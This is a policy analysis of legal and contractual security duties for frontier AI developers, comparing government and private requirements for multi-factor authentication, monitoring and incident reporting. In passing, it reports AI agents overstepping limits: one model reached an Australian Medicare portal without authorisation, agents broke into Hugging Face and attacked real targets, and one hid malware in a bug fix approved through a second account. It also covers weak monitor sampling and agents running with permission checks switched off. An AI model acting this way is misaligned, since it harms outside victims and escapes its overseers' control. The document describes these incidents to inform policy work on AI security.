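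Gillibrand's earlier bill is more specific about what to report. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which she introduced on 2 June, defines a "covered incident" to include the theft of model weights, a model's own attempt to copy them out, and the discovery of a serious failure of access controls, even if nobody has exploited it. A forgotten API key that opens the weight store could therefore count as an incident on the day the developer finds it. According to The Vanguard USA, the notice system in S. 5601 grew out of this bill.

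A House proposal is much weaker. In June, Representative Jackson of Texas offered an amendment to the next defence bill that would have the Secretary issue guidance on access controls, monitoring and anomaly detection at AI contractors. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) states that contractors would not have to adopt any of the guidance.

### How much leverage a contract gives

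Contract conditions have several advantages. Large suppliers already know the NIST standards and have staff who deal with assessors. An agency can write a condition into its next contract without waiting for Congress. For example, a standard contract clause already requires contractors that handle sensitive Pentagon information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Crowell & Moring also expects section 1513 to influence security standards in the wider AI market, which is plausible where a developer finds it cheaper to run one secure system than two.

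The value of a contract limits how much security a buyer can demand. In 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier developers worth up to $200 million each, according to The Vanguard USA. Suppose one of these developers earns a 20% profit on the full amount, or $40 million. If securing its whole research network to the Pentagon's standard costs $100 million, the company loses money by agreeing unless it wants the improvements anyway or expects much more government work. Civilian agencies have even less financial leverage in some deals. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their products for $1. The companies clearly wanted government customers for reasons other than the fee, such as future sales, and an agency can use that interest to negotiate security conditions.

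Security conditions in a contract also end when the contract does. Anthropic objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of US citizens and for lethal autonomous weapons. The government then moved to terminate certain contracts with the company, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Anthropic sued in two courts. The dispute was not about how well Anthropic protects its model weights. But if all federal security duties for developers came from contracts, it could have released a leading developer from those duties while its models remained just as attractive to thieves.

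The Pentagon may also need a particular model too much to enforce its conditions. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Senator Elissa Slotkin said the Pentagon should be using it to find gaps in its own cybersecurity, according to Defense Daily's *Slotkin*. When only one or two companies offer a capability the military wants, a threat to buy elsewhere is not very credible, and officials may waive a security requirement that a developer has missed.

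Security also competes with the government's other aims in these contracts. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs military and intelligence agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the agencies rely on. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that agencies are also to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

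Such a clause could conflict with automatic incident response. Suppose an intruder steals a military user's credentials and starts extracting data through the model. The developer's software would normally end the session at once, but that would also prevent use of the system. A developer that fears losing the contract might switch off automatic containment for military accounts, which a foreign state would most like to control. The contract could avoid this by letting the developer act alone on its own research systems and the original weights, while the military runs the automatic response inside its own copy of the service.

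## What the law requires of private AI developers, and how it differs from government duties

A statute can apply to every developer above a threshold, whereas contract terms apply only to developers that want the contract. But the AI laws that US states have passed so far don't mention MFA, credential monitoring or automatic response. The most specific rules are in a voluntary European Union code.

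### The European Union's duty and its code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. Kodama and Chen (*Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026) explain that the duty applies to any company that used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model it deploys in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. The act doesn't define "adequate", so a company can't tell from the text alone whether it must use multi-factor authentication.

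The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is more specific, with a security appendix that lists objectives and measures for achieving each one.

| Baseline measure | What the Code names | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-factor authentication | MFA for the company network, and for everyone with access to unreleased weights | Whether the method resists phishing |
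| Credential monitoring | Intrusion-detection software on all networks and devices, and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Any search for leaked or stolen credentials |
| Automatic response | A security team that watches for alerts and handles incidents in a "timely and effective manner" | Whether software contains anything by itself, and how fast |

A company could meet the MFA measure with six-digit codes. It could also have detection software on every laptop and still not discover that an infostealer had taken a researcher's session token until the thief used the token.

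A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the substitution to the AI Office. For example, a developer might keep one cluster in a guarded room, disconnected from every network, and argue that this prevents unauthorised network access better than MFA would. This flexibility is sensible because the listed measures don't suit every system, but it works only if someone at the AI Office can judge whether a substitute is adequate.

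Each signatory also sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include insiders, which under the Code include AI models that try to copy themselves out. It must also include outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million. These figures closely match those for crime syndicates in RAND's third security level (SL3), so even the lowest goal a signatory may choose is well above what the three baseline measures can achieve. The goal needs to include state hackers only if the company expects them.

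The Code's most detailed protections apply to unreleased weights: a register of every copy, encryption, limits on how fast an interface can send data out, and a review of access rights at least every six months. The measures for the company network help protect code and research insights, but the appendix has no measures specifically for them. The security commitment also stops applying to a model once a more capable model's weights are publicly available. This makes sense for the weights, since a thief could download the better model's instead, but less sense for the techniques behind the model, which may still be secret.

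Companies do much of the checking themselves. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report that describes its security goal, its security measures and any substitutes for them. The Code calls for outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company makes the first judgment about whether it is.

### What signing the Code means

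Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show that it complies with the act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that have signed the security chapter, and Meta has refused. Kodama and Chen note that a company that hasn't signed has to explain how its own measures satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's one by one. It may also face more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about what the company does.

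Meta therefore has the same legal duty as OpenAI and lacks only the easiest way to show that it complies. It could in theory protect its weights without MFA, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its alternative works as well as the measures in the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested when the Code came out that it might shape expectations well beyond Europe as a minimum standard of practice.

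The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, and it made requests about security practices that month. The act lets it demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. False or incomplete answers to a request can also bring a fine. The Commission can ask whether a developer uses hardware keys, even though the act never mentions them.

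### California: describe it, then do it

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these larger developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights".

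Suppose two developers publish these sentences:

- Developer A: "Everyone who can read model weights signs in with a hardware key, and software ends any session flagged as stolen within one minute."
- Developer B: "We restrict access to model weights using controls consistent with industry practice."

If one contractor at developer A signs in with a code from a phone, the company has broken its framework and risks a penalty. Developer B could allow the same sign-in and argue that many companies do. The act's main strength is that it makes promises enforceable, but this also gives lawyers a reason to remove the specific ones.

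The framework must describe how the company takes account of national standards and industry-wide best practices, so a very thin description would be embarrassing and might not comply. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. But a developer may redact details to protect its own security, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Both rules are reasonable, since attackers read these documents too and security measures go out of date. Together, though, they may make it hard for outsiders to tell what the company has promised at any given moment.

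Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer that discovers a theft doesn't have to report it under SB 53 unless it has hurt someone. Under the EU's Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, which expressly includes the theft of weights.

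### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was tougher in its first version. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised that version for requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. The requirement would have let the state act against developers with poor security as well as those that broke a promise. Lawmakers then repealed that text and replaced it with a new article, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the result as closer to California's law, with a threshold based on revenue instead of computing power.

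New York, however, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Developer B's sentence would be hard to defend as detailed. New York's act also gives rulemaking power to a new state office, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Depending on how far that power reaches, New York may be able to specify what a security description must contain without passing another law. California can't do this as easily because its Department of Technology only recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, and the legislature may ignore those recommendations.

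Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits are annual, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists cybersecurity among the topics that each developer's framework must address. The state's general duty to protect models against theft and tampering therefore seems to work much as it does in California, where the company must write a framework and follow it. An auditor could find that a contractor lacks a hardware key if the framework requires one, but would have little to test if the framework makes only general commitments.

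| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
| Revenue at which most duties apply | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Security duty | Describe practices and follow them | Describe them in detail and follow them | Describe them, follow them and undergo a yearly audit |
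| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the later Illinois start date, and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the state's reporting times. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's penalties. The Illinois penalty figures come from Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a local news report that cites the bill. According to the same report, only the attorney general can seek those penalties. Private citizens cannot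 sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

These acts apply to developers wherever they are based. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each covers any developer whose models are available to users in the state, which in effect means every major developer in the world. The firm also cites a projection that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold will exempt most of the smaller companies developing those models from the heavier duties.

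The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $90 million a day, so its revenue matches the largest Californian penalty in roughly 16 minutes. The largest European fine would be much higher. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, and a 3% fine would be about $138 million. A state could seek several penalties if it proved several violations, and a public finding that a developer had lied about its security might cost the developer more in lost customers than any of these penalties.

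### Federal policy without a duty

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to create a framework under which developers may give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order doesn't define the models it covers, and Crowell & Moring note that it leaves this to the director of the National Security Agency. Testing a model before release can show whether criminals could use it for cyberattacks, but officials would learn whether the developer's staff sign in with hardware keys only if they asked and the company chose to answer.

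On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The internal controls could include access controls, credential monitoring and incident response, but the reported terms don't require these measures, and no court can enforce the accord.

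Federal guidance on incident reporting could still become binding through California law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but breaking it would violate SB 53 and could bring a state penalty. This route covers only incident reporting, so it couldn't make federal advice on MFA mandatory.

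### Rules for any company

Frontier developers must also follow laws written for businesses in general. Some of these are more specific than the AI statutes about sign-in and monitoring, though each protects something other than model security.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, lists cloud computing and data-centre services among its sectors, but not AI development. It can apply to an AI developer that provides those services, but it is less clear whether it applies to one that only sells access to a model. Companies within its scope must use MFA "where appropriate" and have procedures for handling incidents. A 2024 Commission regulation also requires cloud and data-centre providers to monitor their networks, continuously or at intervals, using automated tools as far as feasible. The regulation treats an incident as significant if it could let trade secrets leak, and the company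 must then send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Model weights would almost certainly qualify as trade secrets, so for a company in scope, NIS2 sets a shorter deadline for reporting stolen weights than the AI Act's code of practice does.

Laws on personal data require companies to report some breaches of customer data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Every US state also has its own breach-notification law. A developer that loses the chat histories of a million users therefore has to notify many people quickly, but these laws usually don't apply if it loses only model weights.

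California's privacy regulations come close to a security baseline. Since January 2026, they have required companies that process a large amount of personal information to undergo yearly cybersecurity audits, with the first reports from large companies due in 2028. The auditor must review a list of measures that includes phishing-resistant MFA for staff, network monitoring and incident response. A company may leave out a measure that doesn't suit its systems if the audit explains why. The audit covers systems that hold personal information, so a separate research network could fall outside it, as it can under FedRAMP.

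The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. If a developer falsely claims to use hardware keys everywhere, the claim may be deceptive. Poor security can also be unfair when it causes substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid. In settlements after breaches, the FTC has required individual companies to use MFA, including the alcohol-delivery service Drizly and the education company Chegg. It has good reason to name specific measures, because in 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a "reasonable" security programme, which the court found too vague to enforce.

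These powers mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and to one company at a time. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, only for violating an existing order. Theft of model weights also fits the unfairness test poorly, since customers may suffer no traceable harm. The deception test seems more promising, because the FTC could compare what a developer does with the frameworks it publishes under SB 53 and the public promises it made under the White House accord.

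### What a listed company must disclose

Anthropic's shares began trading in mid-November 2026, which brought it under the disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its registration document runs to 335 pages, nearly a third of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warns investors that state-backed hackers or insiders could access data about its models, and that outsiders may pressure employees to share secrets. Constantin reports that Anthropic also wrote that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities".

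Like any insider, a false applicant who gets the job can pass MFA. The filing also matters under the EU's Code, which requires a company to plan for state hackers if it expects them. A developer that has warned its shareholders about state hackers would find it hard to tell the AI Office that it doesn't expect them.

Risk warnings describe what could go wrong and need not reveal which defences exist. Listed companies must also describe in their annual reports how they identify and manage material cybersecurity risks, what the board oversees and who in management is responsible. A company can satisfy this rule with a paragraph about its processes, without saying how people sign in to its systems. Anthropic's first annual report should come in the spring of 2027.

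A listed company also has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company has to decide whether it is without unreasonable delay. The attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

If someone steals the weights of Anthropic's best model on a Monday, and the company discovers the theft on Wednesday and judges it material on Friday, the SEC's rules require it to tell the public by the following Thursday. SB 53 would require no report unless someone got hurt. But the SEC's test is based on what matters to investors, who care about the company's value, so it can miss what matters most to everyone else. An old model that still helps with cyberattacks may be worth little to shareholders, so its theft might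 never count as material. The value of a stolen research insight is even harder to estimate.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Business Today describes it as a reported breach of the country's health-system database. OpenAI learned of the access in August, one to three months later, and told the Australian government in September.

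| Rule | Would it have required OpenAI to report the access? |
| --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved |
| California, SB 53 | No, unless the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls |
| New York and Illinois acts | No, because neither was in force |
| SEC incident disclosure | No, because OpenAI was not a listed company |
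| Australian breach notification | Probably not, because the duty falls on the organisation that holds the records |
| Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord | No, because both are voluntary |

The Code comes closest. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and OpenAI is a signatory. The report was due five days after OpenAI learned of the access, which would have been before September unless OpenAI found out between 27 and 31 August.

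The Code may not have covered this intrusion, though. It doesn't define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious", and OpenAI could argue that a European rule on risks to the European market doesn't apply to an intrusion in Australia. Even if the Code did apply, OpenAI would have had to report to regulators in Brussels, because the Code doesn't oblige a developer to tell the victim.

SB 53 does not cover the case either, but for a different reason. The act was written partly to address cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But a developer must report an attack that has already happened only if it leads to mass casualties, a billion dollars of damage or, where the developer has lost control of the model, an injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get past monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.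 Reading data on a government portal without permission does not meet any of these tests by itself.

The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 might have covered the Medicare access. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a reportable "safety incident" under that version could include a model acting on its own without a user's request, or unauthorised access to weights, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. That version was due to take effect in March 2026 and would have applied by June, but lawmakers replaced its definition with a narrower one for consistency with California. Kodama and Chen describe the final act as quite similar to SB 53 apart from its faster reporting and more detailed frameworks, so its 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied to the Medicare access either.

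Australian law puts the duty to report a breach on the victim. An agency that has reason to believe someone has obtained personal information from it must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if serious harm is likely. But an agency can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Requiring the developer whose model broke in to report the intrusion would close that gap, provided the victim is among those it must notify.

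None of these rules could have required a report in June or July, because every deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI didn't know about it during those weeks. Only monitoring of its model's activity could have shortened the longest part of the delay.

### Government agencies and private developers compared

A federal agency that tests an unreleased model must provide phishing-resistant sign-in for the staff who handle its copy of the weights. No US statute requires the developer to protect the original weights in the same way.

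| | US civilian agencies | Private frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound | Every agency | Companies above a threshold of computing power and, for most state duties, revenue |
| Are measures named? | Yes, including phishing-resistant MFA for staff, checks for compromised passwords, and logs with alerts | The EU's Code names MFA, detection software and a response team, and allows substitutes; the state AI acts leave the choice to the company |
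| Assets covered | All of the agency's information and systems | Mainly unreleased weights; privacy laws add personal data |
| Who checks | The agency's own officials, its inspector general, the White House budget office (OMB), CISA and GAO | The EU's AI Office, and a yearly auditor in Illinois; otherwise mostly the company itself |
| Reporting time | One hour to CISA, and seven days to Congress for a major incident | Five days under the EU's Code; 72 hours to 15 days under state acts that exclude most thefts |
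| Sanction | Pressure on budgets, critical public reports, and refusal to let a system operate | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation in the states; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million in the EU |

Some of these differences follow from who owns the systems. When OMB orders agencies to stop using text-message codes, the government is instructing its own staff about its own computers. It needs no new statute, no agency will sue, and it can withdraw the order if it turns out badly. An official needs authority from a legislature to give a private company the same instruction, and the company can challenge the rule in court. Rules for private companies are therefore slower to write and harder to change, so legislators tend to choose duties that will still make sense in ten years, such as publishing a framework.

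The state AI acts cover a narrow range of assets and reportable incidents because they focus on catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define that risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same words as SB 53. Drafters who begin with that definition will naturally treat stolen weights as a step towards harm and the harm itself as the event to report. Agencies' rules grew out of concern for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they count a theft as an incident whatever the thief does next. The states' approach is a poor choice for weights, because other developers need the warning while the thief is still trying the same method on them.

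Legislators also knew much less about developers' security than about agencies' security. NIST had published its catalogue of controls long before OMB ordered phishing-resistant sign-in, and auditors had spent years checking which agencies complied. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently and fully enough to protect the public. It therefore asked for information first, which is reasonable if someone later uses that information to set a standard. SB 53 has no mechanism for setting one, which was one of Americans for Responsible Innovation's main objections to copying it nationally.

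Politics explains much of the remaining difference. The federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements for AI, which leaves binding rules to the states. Each state wants to keep the companies' goodwill and avoid contradicting its neighbours. New York dropped a general duty of reasonable protection and ended up with a law close to California's. This makes compliance easier, since developers can satisfy three states with one framework and modest changes. It also means that the lightest of the early laws most influenced the others.

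Agencies' duties became specific partly because their failures were public and expensive. Congress passed a law requiring agencies to use MFA in December 2015, a few months after the government disclosed the breach at the Office of Personnel Management. It is harder for lawmakers to respond to breaches at AI developers with legislation, because they may never learn that model weights were stolen if the company has no duty to report it.

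## The case for and against a legal requirement

The argument for requiring MFA, credential monitoring and automatic response by law has four premises:

1. A breach at a frontier developer harms people outside the company.
2. Developers will not secure themselves well enough without a rule.
3. The three measures materially reduce the risk.
4. A regulator can require them at a cost below the benefit.

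The argument needs all four. If a breach hurt only the developer, for example, its shareholders could decide how much to spend on preventing one. The evidence of harm to outsiders is strong. Whether developers would do enough without a legal requirement is more contested, and the answer varies by security measure.

### Who pays for a breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests. Stolen weights could do more damage, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its model Mythos 5 ran without cyber safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's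 commentary on the company's report of the same name, says ten runs led to action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malware inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve the change.

A thief who copied Mythos 5 could run it in much the same state. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to work faster and with fewer resources. Anthropic found no such activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so theft would give attackers a model they have apparently been unable to misuse so far.

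Some harm would never cost the developer money. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on model weights, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a future war. The weakness doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

There are two good reasons to think theft does less harm to outsiders than it seems to. First, models with freely available weights keep improving, and if they match a stolen model six months later, the theft has brought the danger forward by six months. Second, Anthropic argued in 2025 that large-scale biological misuse would more likely follow from a jailbreak, a way of talking a model out of its safeguards, than from stolen weights. Neither argument covers harm that doesn't involve stolen weights, such as harm to customers whose data leaks or to companies that a hijacked agent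 attacks, so the premise that outsiders are harmed holds even for someone who doubts the worst scenarios.

### What developers have promised

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends most of the baseline. It advises companies to use phishing-resistant MFA, avoid permanent credentials, require two or more administrators for critical actions, monitor users for anomalies, and have a tested incident response plan. It also suggests independent audits, even where no law requires them. It does not mention searching criminal markets for stolen logins or using software to contain intruders automatically. The Forum drew its advice from members' publications and talks with their security experts, so the advice reflects what those companies consider good practice, but it doesn't show how many of them follow it.

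Of the twelve developers that had published a safety policy by December 2025, all but the South Korean company Naver promised to secure their model weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The promises vary widely.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the protections it calls ASL-3. For models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most state operations, but says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. It promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

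OpenAI promises "appropriate security controls" during the development of models that reach its High capability threshold. Nevo found no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes behind that promise. He also found that Google DeepMind planned only security level 2 (SL2), which isn't designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for a model that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. METR quotes a later version of DeepMind's framework than the one Nevo examined.

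Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR lists both companies as promising to protect weights, but it does not list xAI as setting conditions for halting development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring policy on each criterion would score 54%.

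The scores cover much more than security, with criteria ranging from forecasting threats to board oversight, and the criteria build on a framework by some of the same researchers. The scores also measure only what a company has written down, and its practice may be better or worse. A regulator can make more use of the finding that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often make it impossible for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

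Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after that assessment. The new version drops the lists of required controls for future models and focuses instead on what a developer should be able to argue about the safety of its systems. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company both makes the argument and judges it: "They decide what is a good argument." Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

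### What developers do

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten security controls, including hardware keys, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, approval by two people for access to weights, and central monitoring for anomalies. These appear to cover MFA and much of credential monitoring. But Anthropic removed caveats on six of them from the public version without saying which, so readers can't tell whether every employee and contractor has to use a hardware key.

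The same document describes several gaps. Anthropic uses AI models to check samples of its internal AI traffic for dangerous behaviour. The incidents in which its models attacked outside systems all happened in a category of traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. If sampling is random and an agent sends 100 bad requests, the chance that the monitor checks at least one is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%.

In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered these agents only because they noticed the jobs were missing.

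In a third case, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a platform to steal an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and then cut off the access within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

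Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes these disclosures and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. They suggest that a developer with hardware keys, central monitoring and more than 100 security controls still had people and systems that its controls didn't cover. It would be unfair to conclude from them that Anthropic is less secure than companies that publish less.

### Whether leading developers reach SL3

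Published opinions differ about whether any developer can stop crime syndicates and insiders, as RAND's SL3 requires, and the reasons behind them are thin.

| Who | Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | No company meets SL3 | A statement in a policy paper, with no test of any company |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026 | Frontier companies are broadly at SL3 | A general judgement, plus some measures that Anthropic has disclosed |
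| The Financial Times report from the autumn of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3 | Reporting that Reuters could not verify |
| Anthropic | Its protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage | Its own assessment, partly withheld |

Belfield's claim and the essay's could both have been right when published, because developers had about two years between the two to improve. The essay notes that Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its machines, a measure RAND lists under SL4. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does this through the network rather than the special hardware that SL4 requires.

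Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but different scopes. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for states from ASL-3, while RAND's SL3 is partly meant to protect against insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can reliably stop a state that uses chains of unpublished software flaws.

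Even the claim about corporate espionage is disputed. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a November 2025 post by the LessWrong writer habryka, argued that a developer's weights are no safer than the cloud companies that store them. If a thief had a 2% chance each year of success against the developer's own systems and a 1% chance against each of three cloud companies, the total chance would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.99^3, or about 4.9%, more than double the risk from the developer's systems alone. habryka's best interpretation was that Anthropic counts cloud companies' staff as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, whom its commitment excludes. He considered this an extreme stretch of the word "insider". Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied with a note on the post. The dispute was over what Anthropic's commitment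 covers, and habryka did not claim that anyone had broken in.

No published penetration test supports any of these claims, which matters for the market as well as for regulators. Customers and investors who can't tell a secure developer from an insecure one won't pay more for security, so a developer earns little from security improvements that outsiders can't see.

### Self-interest and competition

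A developer loses a great deal if a rival copies its best model, so it has good reason to guard its secrets. The question is whether that reason is strong enough. A company gains from a security measure when

(reduction in the yearly chance of a breach) × (the company's own loss) > cost.

A security measure benefits society when it reduces everyone's expected losses, including the company's, by more than it costs. Suppose a measure costs $20 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious breach by one percentage point. If the company would lose $1 billion in a breach, the measure saves it $10 million a year on average, so it declines. If outsiders would lose another $3 billion, the measure saves $40 million a year in total, twice its cost.

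Competition can widen this gap. Nevo argues that a developer that invests heavily in security while its rivals do not falls behind. Suppose strict separation between research teams would save each of two rivals $100 million in expected theft losses but delay its next model. The delay costs $300 million in lost customers if only one company accepts it, and $50 million each if both do. A company that acts alone therefore has a net loss of $200 million, but each gains $50 million if both act. Neither will go first, although both would be better off under a rule that bound them equally. In its policy, Anthropic gives this problem as the reason for dropping some unilateral commitments.

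Both arguments are strongest for expensive security measures. They are much weaker for hardware keys, which cost little and don't delay a model by weeks. A developer's own interest should be enough to justify hardware keys, and the largest developers seem to use them. Gaps in cheap measures arise because companies grow quickly, nobody is responsible for an old account, and nobody notices the gap until someone exploits it. Microsoft and UnitedHealth both had policies requiring MFA when intruders found accounts without it. A law would help prevent such failures mainly through deadlines and inspections, since the company already agrees with the rule.

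Developers have recently done a lot of security work without a law requiring it. OpenAI reportedly moved part of its engineering staff to security work in August 2026. In May, Anthropic postponed research on isolated networks to concentrate on many smaller improvements. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, and it aims to complete a "strong majority" of its list of improvements by July 2027. By January 2027, it also wants to have comprehensive records of its critical AI development and use AI models to search them for threats.

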